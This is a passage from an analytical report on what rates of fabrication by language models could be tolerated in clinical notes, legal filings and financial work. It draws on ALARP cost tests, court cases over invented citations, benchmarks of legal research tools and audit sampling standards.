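The evidence supports the doctors' factual claims. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes written by people had an average of one error and four omissions each. If those errors were distributed at random, about 63% of the notes contained at least one. With the best instructions, GPT-4 produced three fabrications and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or 0.12 and 2.2 per note, both lower than the averages for people. Both doctors and software would therefore fail a limit of one note in 100 for errors of any kind. That limit is more reasonable for major fabrications alone.

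It is harder to show that the software is more accurate than doctors. Those figures come from two studies with different markers, and the second figure is the result of repeated tuning. When Asgari and colleagues compared the two directly, clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications than GPT-4's and fewer omissions. Which is more accurate therefore depends on which error matters more, and a vendor could make the software look better by reporting only fabrications. The clinicians also worked for the company and wrote their notes from transcripts. In a clinic, a doctor writes from memory, often with the next patient waiting, and probably leaves out more.

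A tool that drafts medical notes should be judged by comparing the notes doctors sign when they use it with the notes they write without it. Suppose that doctors who write their own notes put a major error in 2% of them, and that the tool puts one in 2.5% of its drafts. If doctors catch half of the tool's errors, 1.25% of the signed notes will contain one. If they catch a fifth, the share is 2%, and the tool makes no difference to safety. The hospital would have to measure the error rate in its doctors' own notes before it introduced the tool, because afterwards there may be few unaided notes left to measure.

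If AI clearly outperformed doctors, that would still not settle what fabrication rate to tolerate. Under ALARP, the hospital would have to buy the cheap automatic check even if its notes had already improved. Similarly, HSE does not let a factory leave a guard off a new machine just because the old one injured more people.

Comparison with doctors is more useful for judging whether a limit is too strict. If a tool with human review produces more major errors than doctors alone, the hospital needs a strong reason to use it, such as a severe shortage of doctors. If it produces fewer, a regulator that bans it for exceeding an absolute limit will leave patients with more dangerous notes. A limit on fabrications should therefore be no stricter than the record of the people the tool would replace, unless a better tool is available.

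### Notes, decision support and advice to patients

The earlier formula for a patient's yearly risk gives very different limits for different uses. The inputs in the table are assumptions chosen to be plausible. The fourth column is based on the average patient's risk of death, and the fifth on the rule of three.

| Use | Outputs per patient a year | Missed, and chance that a missed one kills | Broadly acceptable up to | Clean cases needed |
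|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 5 | 50%, 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 750 |
| Decision support for doctors | 1 | 50%, 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Lifestyle advice to patients | 50 | 100%, 1 in a million | 2% | 150 |
| Advice to patients on medicines or test results | 50 | 100%, 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |

None of the studies suggests that tools for clinical notes achieve a fabrication rate as low as 0.4% of drafts. A hospital could still defend a rate of 2% or 3%, which would put the risk in the tolerable band, if it could show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It would need a filter like the one TORTUS tested, instructions that let the model leave a field blank, and a measured catch rate. It would also have to count omissions, which may do more harm in total than fabrications. If a rival tool reached 1% at a similar price, the hospital could no longer defend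 3%.

Decision support needs a lower limit because an answer about treatment leads directly to a decision. Doctors often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may be less likely to spot a false one. The test of SmartGuideline's later version was too small to show that it meets the 0.2% in the table. But even at 0.7%, the upper limit from that test, the average patient's yearly risk of death would be 3.5 in a million, well inside the tolerable band. GPT-4o, which fabricated in about 5% of its answers, would also be in that band, at 26 in a million if all of its fabrications were equally dangerous. But a hospital that chose it would struggle to claim that the risk was ALARP when a tool that fabricated much less was available for the same job.

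In American law, a doctor's ability to check software's recommendations can already determine whether the software is regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. Software that advises patients can't use this exemption. The distinction is sensible, but a tool could meet the review condition by linking to its sources even if doctors seldom opened the links.

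The British rules depend more on what the manufacturer intends. MHRA's case study report treats fabrications as safety risks for the manufacturer to control, whereas features designed to support clinical decisions may move a product into a higher class. TORTUS argued that this distinction may not be enough for language models, because a note-taking tool that invents a finding can influence a diagnosis whatever its maker intended. It said its own unfiltered notes had drifted into the territory of Class IIa, the next class up. The argument has some force, but a doctor's handwritten note can mislead a colleague in the same way without being considered decision support. A limit on major fabrications would address the danger more directly than a change of class.

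Advice to patients covers the widest range. Numan, a British company that also took part in the AI Airlock, has an AI coach called Nu for people on its weight-loss programme, some of whom take anti-obesity drugs. Nu gives general advice about food, exercise and motivation, and Numan does not consider it a medical device. At present it belongs in the third row of the table, where a fabrication rate of 2% might do little harm, since an invented fact about the calories in a banana, for example, is unlikely to hurt anybody.

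Numan is considering whether to let Nu explain blood test results. That could move it to the fourth row, where the tolerable rate is a hundred times lower, even though the patient would be using the same coach in the same app. Participants in Numan's workshop doubted that a disclaimer would keep a product outside device law if its features encouraged patients to seek medical interpretation. A disclaimer would also do little to reduce the fabrication rate. The workshop that put "patient engagement" in the safe zone should have divided it by subject.

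The other difficulty is when to check messages. Numan's safety classifier, Aegis, reviews Nu's messages by the criteria its clinicians and coaches use, but only after patients have received them. This can reveal a pattern of errors, and Numan could contact a patient who had received bad advice, but it can't stop the patient from reading it. Running Aegis before each message is sent would be safer, but when Numan asked whether this might change how the regulator classifies the system, the answer was unclear. If a company could avoid regulation by checking messages later, the rules would discourage a precaution that ALARP would probably require.

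For answers about medicines and test results, a vendor would need about 15,000 test answers with no fabrications to support a rate of 0.02%, and would have to repeat the test after any major change to the model. Few companies are likely to do this. There are cheaper ways to reduce the risk, such as showing patients text that a pharmacist has approved, or passing the question to a nurse. If these would answer most patients' questions, a company could not easily show that the risk of letting a model write freely was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even at a fabrication rate that would be good for clinical notes.

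## What fabrication rate could be tolerated in law?

A lawyer who drafts a court document with a language model risks three kinds of error. The model may cite a case that doesn't exist, cite a real case for something the court never decided, or get the facts of the client's dispute wrong. Each kind needs its own limit because some take much more effort to check for than others.

### Three kinds of error

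A London housing case shows how easily a false citation can pass for a real one. Frederick Ayinde sued the London Borough of Haringey for not housing him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness. The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) records that his barrister cited a case called *El Gendi v Camden* and summarised its findings. That case doesn't exist, and the reference number she gave belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Four other cases she cited don't exist either. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to provide accommodation, when the Act says only that it "may".

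A misdescribed case is harder to spot than an invented one because the case is real. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not appear in the cases he had cited. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. Such errors are common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters in the largest database of AI errors in court involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

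Errors of fact can enter a case through witness statements. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews in an assault case. The officer asked for a tear-jerking personal statement that would achieve "the highest sentence". A prompt like that can lead a model to add feelings and events that the mother never described. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, though it rejected the offender's challenge to his four-year sentence.

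### What each check costs

Under the cost test from industrial safety, the tolerable error rate is very different for invented and misdescribed cases. Suppose a lawyer's time costs £3 a minute. Looking up a citation takes two minutes, reading the relevant part of the case takes 20, and software can do the lookup for 10p. Suppose also that an error that reaches the court does £4,000 of harm, the total that the barrister and the law centre in Ayinde's case had to pay Haringey, and that a milder error does £400. The table shows how rare an error must be before a lawyer could skip the check, using a disproportion factor of 2 and assuming the check always works.

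| Check | Cost per citation | If an error does £4,000 of harm | If an error does £400 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software looks up the case | 10p | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Lawyer looks up the case | £6 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 130 |
| Lawyer reads the case | £60 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 13 |

No model in published tests has a rate of invented cases close to 1 in 80,000. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number. GPT-3.5 invented about 25%, a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, 6.57%. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one invented case 22% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and 74%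 of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models may do better, but their rate would have to be almost a thousand times lower than that version of GPT-4o's before a lawyer could skip a lookup that costs 10p.

The tolerable rate of invented cases in a filed document is therefore close to zero. The few that remain should be those the lookup gets wrong, for example because a database lacks unpublished decisions.

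Checking for misdescribed cases involves a real trade-off, because somebody has to read the judgment. On these figures, if each error does £4,000 of harm, a lawyer must read every cited case when the tool misdescribes more than 1 in 130. If the harm is £400, the threshold rises to 1 in 13. HSE designed its margin in favour of safety for injuries. When only money is at stake, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may be enough, and dropping the margin would double every rate in the table. In a criminal appeal, where a misdescribed precedent could keep somebody in prison, the harm would be far greater than £4,000 and the lawyer should read every cited case.

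Software can't yet take over the reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added case summaries written by language models. When asked to find the errors, GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, found 83% of the misdescribed cases and 95% of the misquotations, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Its overall scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That share would be higher in ordinary briefs, where errors are less common than in the test, which had one in a quarter of its citations.

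How easily a fact can be checked depends on where the evidence is. A date or a sum of money in the client's file takes a minute to confirm, but only the witness can confirm what the witness saw. Judges are also less able to catch an invented memory than an invented case, because they can look up the case but have no independent record of the events. A model can safely put a client's invoices in order, but it should not draft a witness's statement unless the witness then checks every line.

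### What courts require

Courts have focused on lawyers' duty to check their sources, not on how often an AI tool is wrong. In Ayinde's case, the judge who first dealt with the false citations ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred them to their regulators. In June 2025 the High Court used this case and another to set out the duty of all lawyers in England and Wales. Those who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them in court or in advice to a client. The same applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

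The barrister denied using AI to prepare the document, although she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court never established where the cases came from. It considered that the threshold for contempt proceedings was met whether she had included the false citations deliberately or had used AI and untruthfully denied it. It decided against starting proceedings, partly because a summary hearing could not easily settle the facts.

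The barrister may have had no access to textbooks or subscription databases in her chambers, but the court thought this at most a marginal excuse, because she could have searched the National Archives website. This resembles HSE's rule that a firm's ability to pay is irrelevant. The case also shows that a second reader may not catch fabrications. The law centre did not usually check barristers' citations, because it had not occurred to its staff that a barrister would cite cases that don't exist.

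The best-known American decision is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged by the airline's lawyers and the court, they produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, more for failing to check the cases and then standing by them than for the original mistake. They also had to write to each judge who was falsely said to have written one of the opinions. False statements about real people can cause separate harm, and have led to data-protection complaints outside the courts.

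In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court reiterated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that in the case, *State v. Smith*, a lawyer admitted that two cases in her brief did not exist but denied that AI had written the passage. The court did not decide where the citations came from. It struck them out, along with the arguments that depended on them, and referred her for possible discipline.

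New rules take a similar approach. Demir lists two proposals from 2026. One, from the State Bar of California, would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The other, from Texas, would require anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites another 2026 change, apparently in Florida, that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited.

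None of these decisions or rules sets a tolerable rate. The duty is to check the citations and remove the false ones, whether the tool invents one case in four or one in 100,000. Like ALARP, the duty concerns precautions, but it is stricter because a lawyer can't argue that checking was too burdensome. For filed documents, reading the cited cases is also established good practice, so the figures in the table would not excuse a lawyer who skipped it. The figures are more useful for earlier decisions, such as which research answers to pursue or which citations a second lawyer should read.

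The advantage of this approach is that a judge doesn't need to know anything about the software. Its weakness is that it puts no pressure on the vendor, because only the customers answer to the judge. If the tool's fabrication rate doubles, every customer has more to check, but the vendor doesn't have to answer for it in court.

The penalties vary with the lawyer's conduct and the damage. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course for one American lawyer, whose motion still partly succeeded. The threat of sanctions has not stopped the problem. guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) includes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI answer in an internet search. Banning chatbots from an office would not prevent this,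 because AI answers now appear in ordinary search results.

### Why the number of cases is not a rate

The best-known figures on fabrications in law come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in spring 2025. It contained 206 cases when he spoke to NPR (2025) that July. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

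| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better models and tools. The 19% fall between the first and third quarters may well be real. The fourth quarter is on pace for about 200 cases, little more than half the third quarter's total. Such a sudden improvement seems unlikely, and some recent decisions have probably not reached the database yet.

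Turning these counts into a rate requires knowing how many court documents people drafted with AI. If the year's 1,390 cases came from 10 million such documents, about 1 in 7,200 led to a recorded case. If they came from 500,000, the rate would be about 1 in 360. The count can also rise while the tools improve. If three times as many people used AI to draft filings and the fabrication rate halved, the number of cases would go up by half.

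The numerator is uncertain too. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on fabricated material. It therefore omits fabrications that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Other collections overcount. Newsroom America reports that a commercial tracker listed *State v. Smith* as a generative AI incident, although the court had not found that AI was involved.

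Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, given how many documents courts receive, but his database can't show it.

### Tests of legal research tools

A test with a fixed set of questions does produce a rate. The best-known one began in 2024, when companies were selling research tools that search a legal database before answering. Some advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without a citation as incomplete. The last column below is calculated from the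 published figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI when the error rate is measured per question, but about half as reliable when it is measured per complete answer. Many of the errors were misdescriptions. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the US Supreme Court's decision in a fraud case. It also described Nebraska's Supreme Court as having reversed the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law.

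The companies and the researchers disagreed about the study's method and about what counts as a hallucination. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused three requests for access to its main research tool, so the first version of the study covered only its Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a much smaller collection of documents. The company gave access after the results came out, and the main tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to count only invented cases and laws as hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations were free of them. Magesh and colleagues replied that by this standard a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and never hallucinate. Their definition is more useful to a lawyer, but a combined figure doesn't distinguish errors that software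 can find for 10p from errors that take 20 minutes' reading to find.

The rates also don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose many questions to probe known weaknesses. Questions with a false premise don't explain the result, though, since the tools did best on those. Grading was another source of error. When a fourth person independently graded a sample of answers, their marks matched the original ones 85% of the time.

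These figures are old, but later tests have not produced a new rate for the same products. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four tools with lawyers on 200 research questions. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that all four did better than the lawyers, even ChatGPT, which is not a specialist legal product. The tools struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions. But LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and that a third company, vLex, withdrew before publication. If the vendors with the weakest results can stay out of a test, its results will make the market look better than it is.

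*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) reports results for eight systems that could be examined fully, each combining a search method with a language model. The 317 questions covered European data protection law and a national civil code. In the best system, which used GPT-5, 1.5% of the claims about data protection law and 1.2% of those about the civil code lacked support. Its answers on data protection made about 18 claims each, compared with seven or eight for the civil code, so 20% of them contained at least one unsupported claim, compared with 8% for the civil code. In the worst system, nearly half the answers on data protection contained at least one unsupported claim.

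A stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts, should give lower figures. But for the civil code it gives 17% of answers instead of 8%, so the two counts must differ in the evidence they use or how they use it. The models are also no longer current.

Demir's test from October 2026 uses newer models and concentrates on misdescribed cases. Each model read a passage from a judgment with the description of a cited case removed, then was asked to choose the right description from a list. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the right description on the list with a wrong one, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models, mostly their makers' cheaper versions and all with little or no reasoning, chose a wrong description for 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so for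 30%. But it also answered "none of these" for 26% of the passages where the right description was on the list.

Combining models worked better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the generative models, chose a wrong description in 18.4% of all passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second, very cheap model agreed, this fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages that a person would have to check unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. In 1,000 passages, the second model prevents 90 wrong citations and adds 97 unnecessary checks. It is worth using if a wrong citation does at least 10% more harm than an unnecessary check, and most lawyers would put the difference much higher. The error rates are a poor guide to real research, in which the right case is probably not missing 31% of the time.

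### Garfield.Law

A regulator can also avoid setting a rate by limiting what the tool may do. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts, from the first letter up to a trial in the small claims court. It handles claims of up to £10,000, according to Legal Cheek.

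The SRA dealt with invented and misdescribed cases by barring the system from proposing case law. Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that the firm, Garfield, also doesn't advise on the merits of a claim. That leaves errors of fact, such as a wrong sum or date, which the client is usually best placed to notice. Garfield takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

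The SRA also required closer supervision while the service was new. Philip Young, the firm's founder, told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking every output, though this would not be viable if the business grew. The usual alternative is to check a random sample, which makes more financial sense. Suppose the average claim is worth £1,000, 1% of claims contain a major fabrication, clients catch half of these, and one in ten of the rest causes the client to lose. The expected loss is 50p a claim, while a solicitor's ten-minute check costs £30, 60 times as much. Even if every claim were worth £10,000, the check would cost six times the expected loss. Checking a random sample of 300 claims once would cost £9,000. If the sample contained no major fabrications, the rate would probably be below 1%.

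The calculation leaves out the debtor, who hasn't approved anything and might pay money he doesn't owe. Samples should therefore include undefended claims, where no opponent has looked for mistakes.

A limit on tasks is easier to enforce than a limit on errors, because an inspector can see at once whether the system cites cases. It also suits a regulator without reliable measurements. But it doesn't adjust when the technology improves. If a tool could look up and quote cases with almost no errors, the ban would deprive small businesses of help without protecting them from much. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the SRA authorised Garfield after an eight-month process and was still monitoring it, so the regulator could relax the ban as evidence accumulates. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* also discusses a second AI-enabled firm, LawFairy,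 so there may soon be more than one firm to compare.

### Litigants without lawyers

Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve self-represented litigants. In Britain, a similar collection by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of them as involving self-represented litigants and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that this doesn't show which group makes more errors. Self-represented litigants may use AI more, or lawyers may catch more of its mistakes before filing.

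*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* suggests that people who describe their problem in everyday terms, or start from a popular misconception about the law, will get more fabrications, because the model may build on the mistaken premise. In partial support of this, Das and colleagues found that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than questions typical of citizens or civil officers.

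Checking is also harder for people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues note that they lack subscriptions to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. A judgment that a lawyer can read in 20 minutes might take someone else two hours, and they might still misread it. If courts required everyone to check for misdescribed cases to a lawyer's standard, some people with good claims would give up.

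Litigants without lawyers can check for free that a case exists, using the National Archives website or CourtListener, an American database run by the charity Free Law Project. A court can reasonably expect them to do this, provided that the form tells them to in plain words. It should be more forgiving of mistakes about what the case means, since people without lawyers were misreading cases long before AI, and the fair comparison is with the document they would have written unaided.

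If courts forgive litigants for citing invented cases, the other side's lawyers have to check the citations, and their client pays for it. Both sides would be better off if the court's filing system looked up every citation when a document was filed. At 10p a citation, checking a document with 20 citations would cost £2, and a litigant could correct an invented case before anybody else spent time on it. A clerk would have to review the citations the system flagged, since some real cases are missing from public databases. Liu and colleagues recommend opening up more legal data for this reason.

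### Fabrications in judges' decisions

Judges use language models too, and Demir notes that their orders are among the documented cases. A fabrication in an order is worse than one in a brief. An opponent has a reason to attack a brief and a judge must decide whether to believe it, but an order may take effect before anybody has checked it, and other courts may follow it.

When a court order cites an invented case, the remedy is usually an appeal, which costs far more than checking the citations. If an appeal costs £10,000 and software can check an order's 20 citations for £2, a court should run the check unless fewer than 1 order in 5,000 would contain an invented case. Reading the cited cases is already part of a judge's job, so it is hard to argue that checking them costs too much.

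Existing rules for judges, like those for lawyers, concern precautions. Under English guidance, which the High Court quoted in Ayinde's case, judges should check anything an AI tool provides before relying on it. Since September 2025, California has required its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address fabricated output. A lawyer who ignores such a duty may face a fine or a disciplinary hearing, but a party who finds an invented case in an order can't ask the judge to pay the costs. A court could reduce the risk by giving both sides a draft order and a few days to check its citations.

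## What fabrication rate could be tolerated in finance?

Finance looks like the easiest field for setting a tolerable fabrication rate because its losses are already in money. A bank can often read the loss from a customer's statement and refund it, whereas a hospital has to put a price on an injury before comparing it with the cost of checking the AI's output. Financial firms also routinely set a risk appetite, the amount of risk their directors are willing to take. Singapore's central bank now expects boards and senior managers to set a clear one for AI, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

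To turn its risk appetite into a tolerable fabrication rate, a bank can divide the customer losses it will accept by the losses customers would suffer if every answer contained a major fabrication. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 2 million questions a year, one major fabrication in 20 costs the customer money, and the average loss is £40. If every answer contained a major fabrication, customers would lose £4 million a year. Directors who will accept losses of £100,000 a year can therefore tolerate major fabrications in 2.5% of answers.

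The tolerable rate depends on whose losses the bank counts. If only one in five customers who lose money complains, and the bank refunds only those who do, a 2.5% fabrication rate costs the bank £20,000. Directors who counted only refunds could accept a rate of 12.5%, at which customers would lose £500,000 and get back £100,000. The bank's risk appetite should cover all customer losses, including unreported ones.

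### Where money is a poor guide

Some losses take years to appear. Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a saver that he can withdraw money from a five-year account at any time, and he discovers the error three years later, when he needs a deposit for a house. By then the bank may have replaced the model and deleted the conversation. To compensate him, it would have to work out which account he would have chosen with the right information.

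A limit on total losses treats 10,000 losses of £10 the same as one loss of £100,000. A bank that lets a chatbot discuss mortgages or pensions therefore needs a separate limit on large individual losses.

The harm from false statements in published accounts is even harder to measure in money. Such statements can mislead thousands of investors who have never dealt with the firm or used its software. If an invented figure raises the share price, sellers gain at buyers' expense. These gains and losses could nearly cancel out in a total, even if some buyers lost their savings.

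### When many firms use the same model

Firms that buy the same model can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten banks use one model in their chatbots, and it misstates a new rule on pension withdrawals. A careful customer who asks a second bank will get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation.

Each bank's average loss doesn't change, but the total for all the banks becomes much less predictable. If *N* banks have yearly losses with the same standard deviation *σ*, and the correlation between any two banks is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is:

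*σ* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*))

If ten banks each have losses with a standard deviation of £1 million, their total losses have a standard deviation of £3.2 million if their errors are independent, £7.4 million if the correlation is 0.5, and £10 million if they are perfectly correlated. All ten banks could stay within their own risk appetites on average and still suffer very large losses in the same year.

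The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises a bank to assess its models' risks in aggregate as well as one by one, because shared data, assumptions or methods could affect several models at once. But it covers only the models inside one bank. A bank cannot see how many of its competitors rely on the same supplier, so a supervisor would have to collect that information, along with reports of serious errors and the model version that produced them.

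### How auditors choose a tolerable rate

Auditors can't examine every transaction in a large company, so they test samples, and they have a long-established method for deciding how many errors to tolerate. The American rules are in *AS 2315*, which dates from 1983. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. *AS 2315* justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. HSE's cost test makes a similar comparison, but with a margin in favour of safety.

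Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment. This requirement is a control, and a payment with no evidence of approval is a deviation. Before testing the control, an auditor chooses a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate she could accept without changing her view of how much the control reduces risk. If she plans to rely heavily on the control and to do no other tests of it, *AS 2315* suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable. If she plans to rely on it less, or has other evidence that it works, she might choose 10% or more.

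The standard gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60. If the auditor finds no deviations, she may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low, but if she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high.

| Deviations in 60 payments | Chance of finding that many or fewer if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 42% |

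If an auditor finds one deviation in the sample of 60 and still accepts the control, the risk of trusting it too much is 19%. That is well above the 5% to 10% that, according to the standard, auditors who like to use numbers might accept. An auditor who expects an occasional deviation would do better to plan a sample of 93 and allow one, which keeps the risk at 5%. Good controls are also more likely to pass this test. If managers fail to approve only 1% of payments, the control will pass 55% of the time with a sample of 60 and no deviations allowed, and 76% of the time with a sample of 93 and one allowed.

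### Using the method for AI output

A bank could use this method to test the human review of AI drafts, but it shouldn't take the 5% as a tolerable fabrication rate. Suppose its analysts use a model to summarise company filings, and must check each summary against the filing and sign it. If the bank examines 60 summaries and finds that the analysts checked them all, the analysts probably skip fewer than 5% of the checks. The bank still wouldn't know how many summaries are false. *AS 2315* likewise notes that an unapproved payment may still be proper, so a given rate of deviations normally leads to a lower rate of misstatements.

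Suppose 2% of the drafts contain a major fabrication, and the analysts skip 5% of the checks and catch 90% of the fabrications in the drafts they check.

| | Share of all summaries |
|---|---|
| False, and nobody checked | 0.10% |
| False, and the analyst missed it | 0.19% |
| Total residual fabrication rate | 0.29% |

A 5% tolerable rate for skipped checks therefore corresponds here to a residual fabrication rate of about 0.3%. A bank that tolerated a 5% fabrication rate instead would accept 17 times as many fabrications. Most of the remaining fabrications come from checks that the analysts did carry out, so checking for signatures would not reveal them. Auditors call this nonsampling risk, because an auditor can fail to recognise a misstatement even if she examines every document.

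The bank would therefore have to compare the signed summaries with the filings and use a much larger sample. By the rule of three, it would need to find no major fabrications in about 1,000 summaries to show that the rate is below 0.3%. If the supplier changes the model in July, the bank should sample the two versions separately, because the rate for the whole year could look acceptable even if the new version's rate is too high.

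Finding omissions requires a different sample. *AS 2315* warns that an auditor can't find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones, and recommends sampling from a source that would include the missing items, such as later payments. Similarly, a bank would have to start from the important facts in the filings, such as a lawsuit mentioned in a footnote, and check whether each one appears in the summaries.

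Under the standard, an auditor who can't test an item should also ordinarily count it as a deviation. An AI system's citation of a page nobody can find should count as a deviation too. Otherwise, a supplier could improve its score by making its sources harder to check.

#### Counting money instead of errors

When auditors test the amounts in an account, they use a tolerable misstatement instead of a tolerable rate. This is the largest dollar error the account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor samples 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects a total overstatement of $60,000. The account would fail under the $50,000 tolerable misstatement that another example uses for a $1 million account.

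This suits AI-generated figures better than a simple count, because a £10 million error counts for more than a £10 error. But a sample of 50 will usually miss a rare misplaced decimal point. Auditors deal with this by examining every item that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. A bank could do the same, checking every AI-generated figure large enough to change a decision and only a sample of the rest.

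#### When the checks are not independent

The standard's appendix also offers a formula for combining several checks. The risk of missing a large misstatement is the product of four risks: that it could arise at all, that the company's controls miss it, that the auditor's broad comparisons miss it, and that her detailed tests miss it. If she will accept an overall risk of 5%, puts the first factor at 100%, and thinks that the controls miss half of large misstatements and the comparisons miss 30%, her detailed tests can have a risk of:

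0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 33%

The multiplication assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose the company's controls and the auditor's comparisons rely on the same language model, so that the comparisons miss everything the controls missed. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.33, or about 17%, more than three times what the auditor intended. An audit firm that uses AI should therefore find out which models its clients use before it counts its own comparisons as an independent check.

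### EY's limits and the rates models achieve

The accounting network EY has published example limits on fabrications for its three kinds of work. They appear in *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues.

| Service | Unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs | Some of the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Fewer than 1 | 98% of outputs show their sources; corrections within 24 hours |
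| Tax | Up to 5 | A person reviews flagged outputs within 12 hours |
| Consulting | Up to 10 | 90% of outputs show their sources; the system declines when unsure |

The order is sensible, since investors rely on audited accounts, while a consultant's client usually gets advice from an expert who can correct it. But Shoeibi and colleagues do not derive the limits from the harm an error would do, and they expect the limits to change. They also count false claims per output, so the strictness of a limit depends on how many claims each output contains. The audit limit allows fewer than one false claim in 20,000 if each output contains 20 claims, but fewer than one in 1,000 if each contains a single figure.

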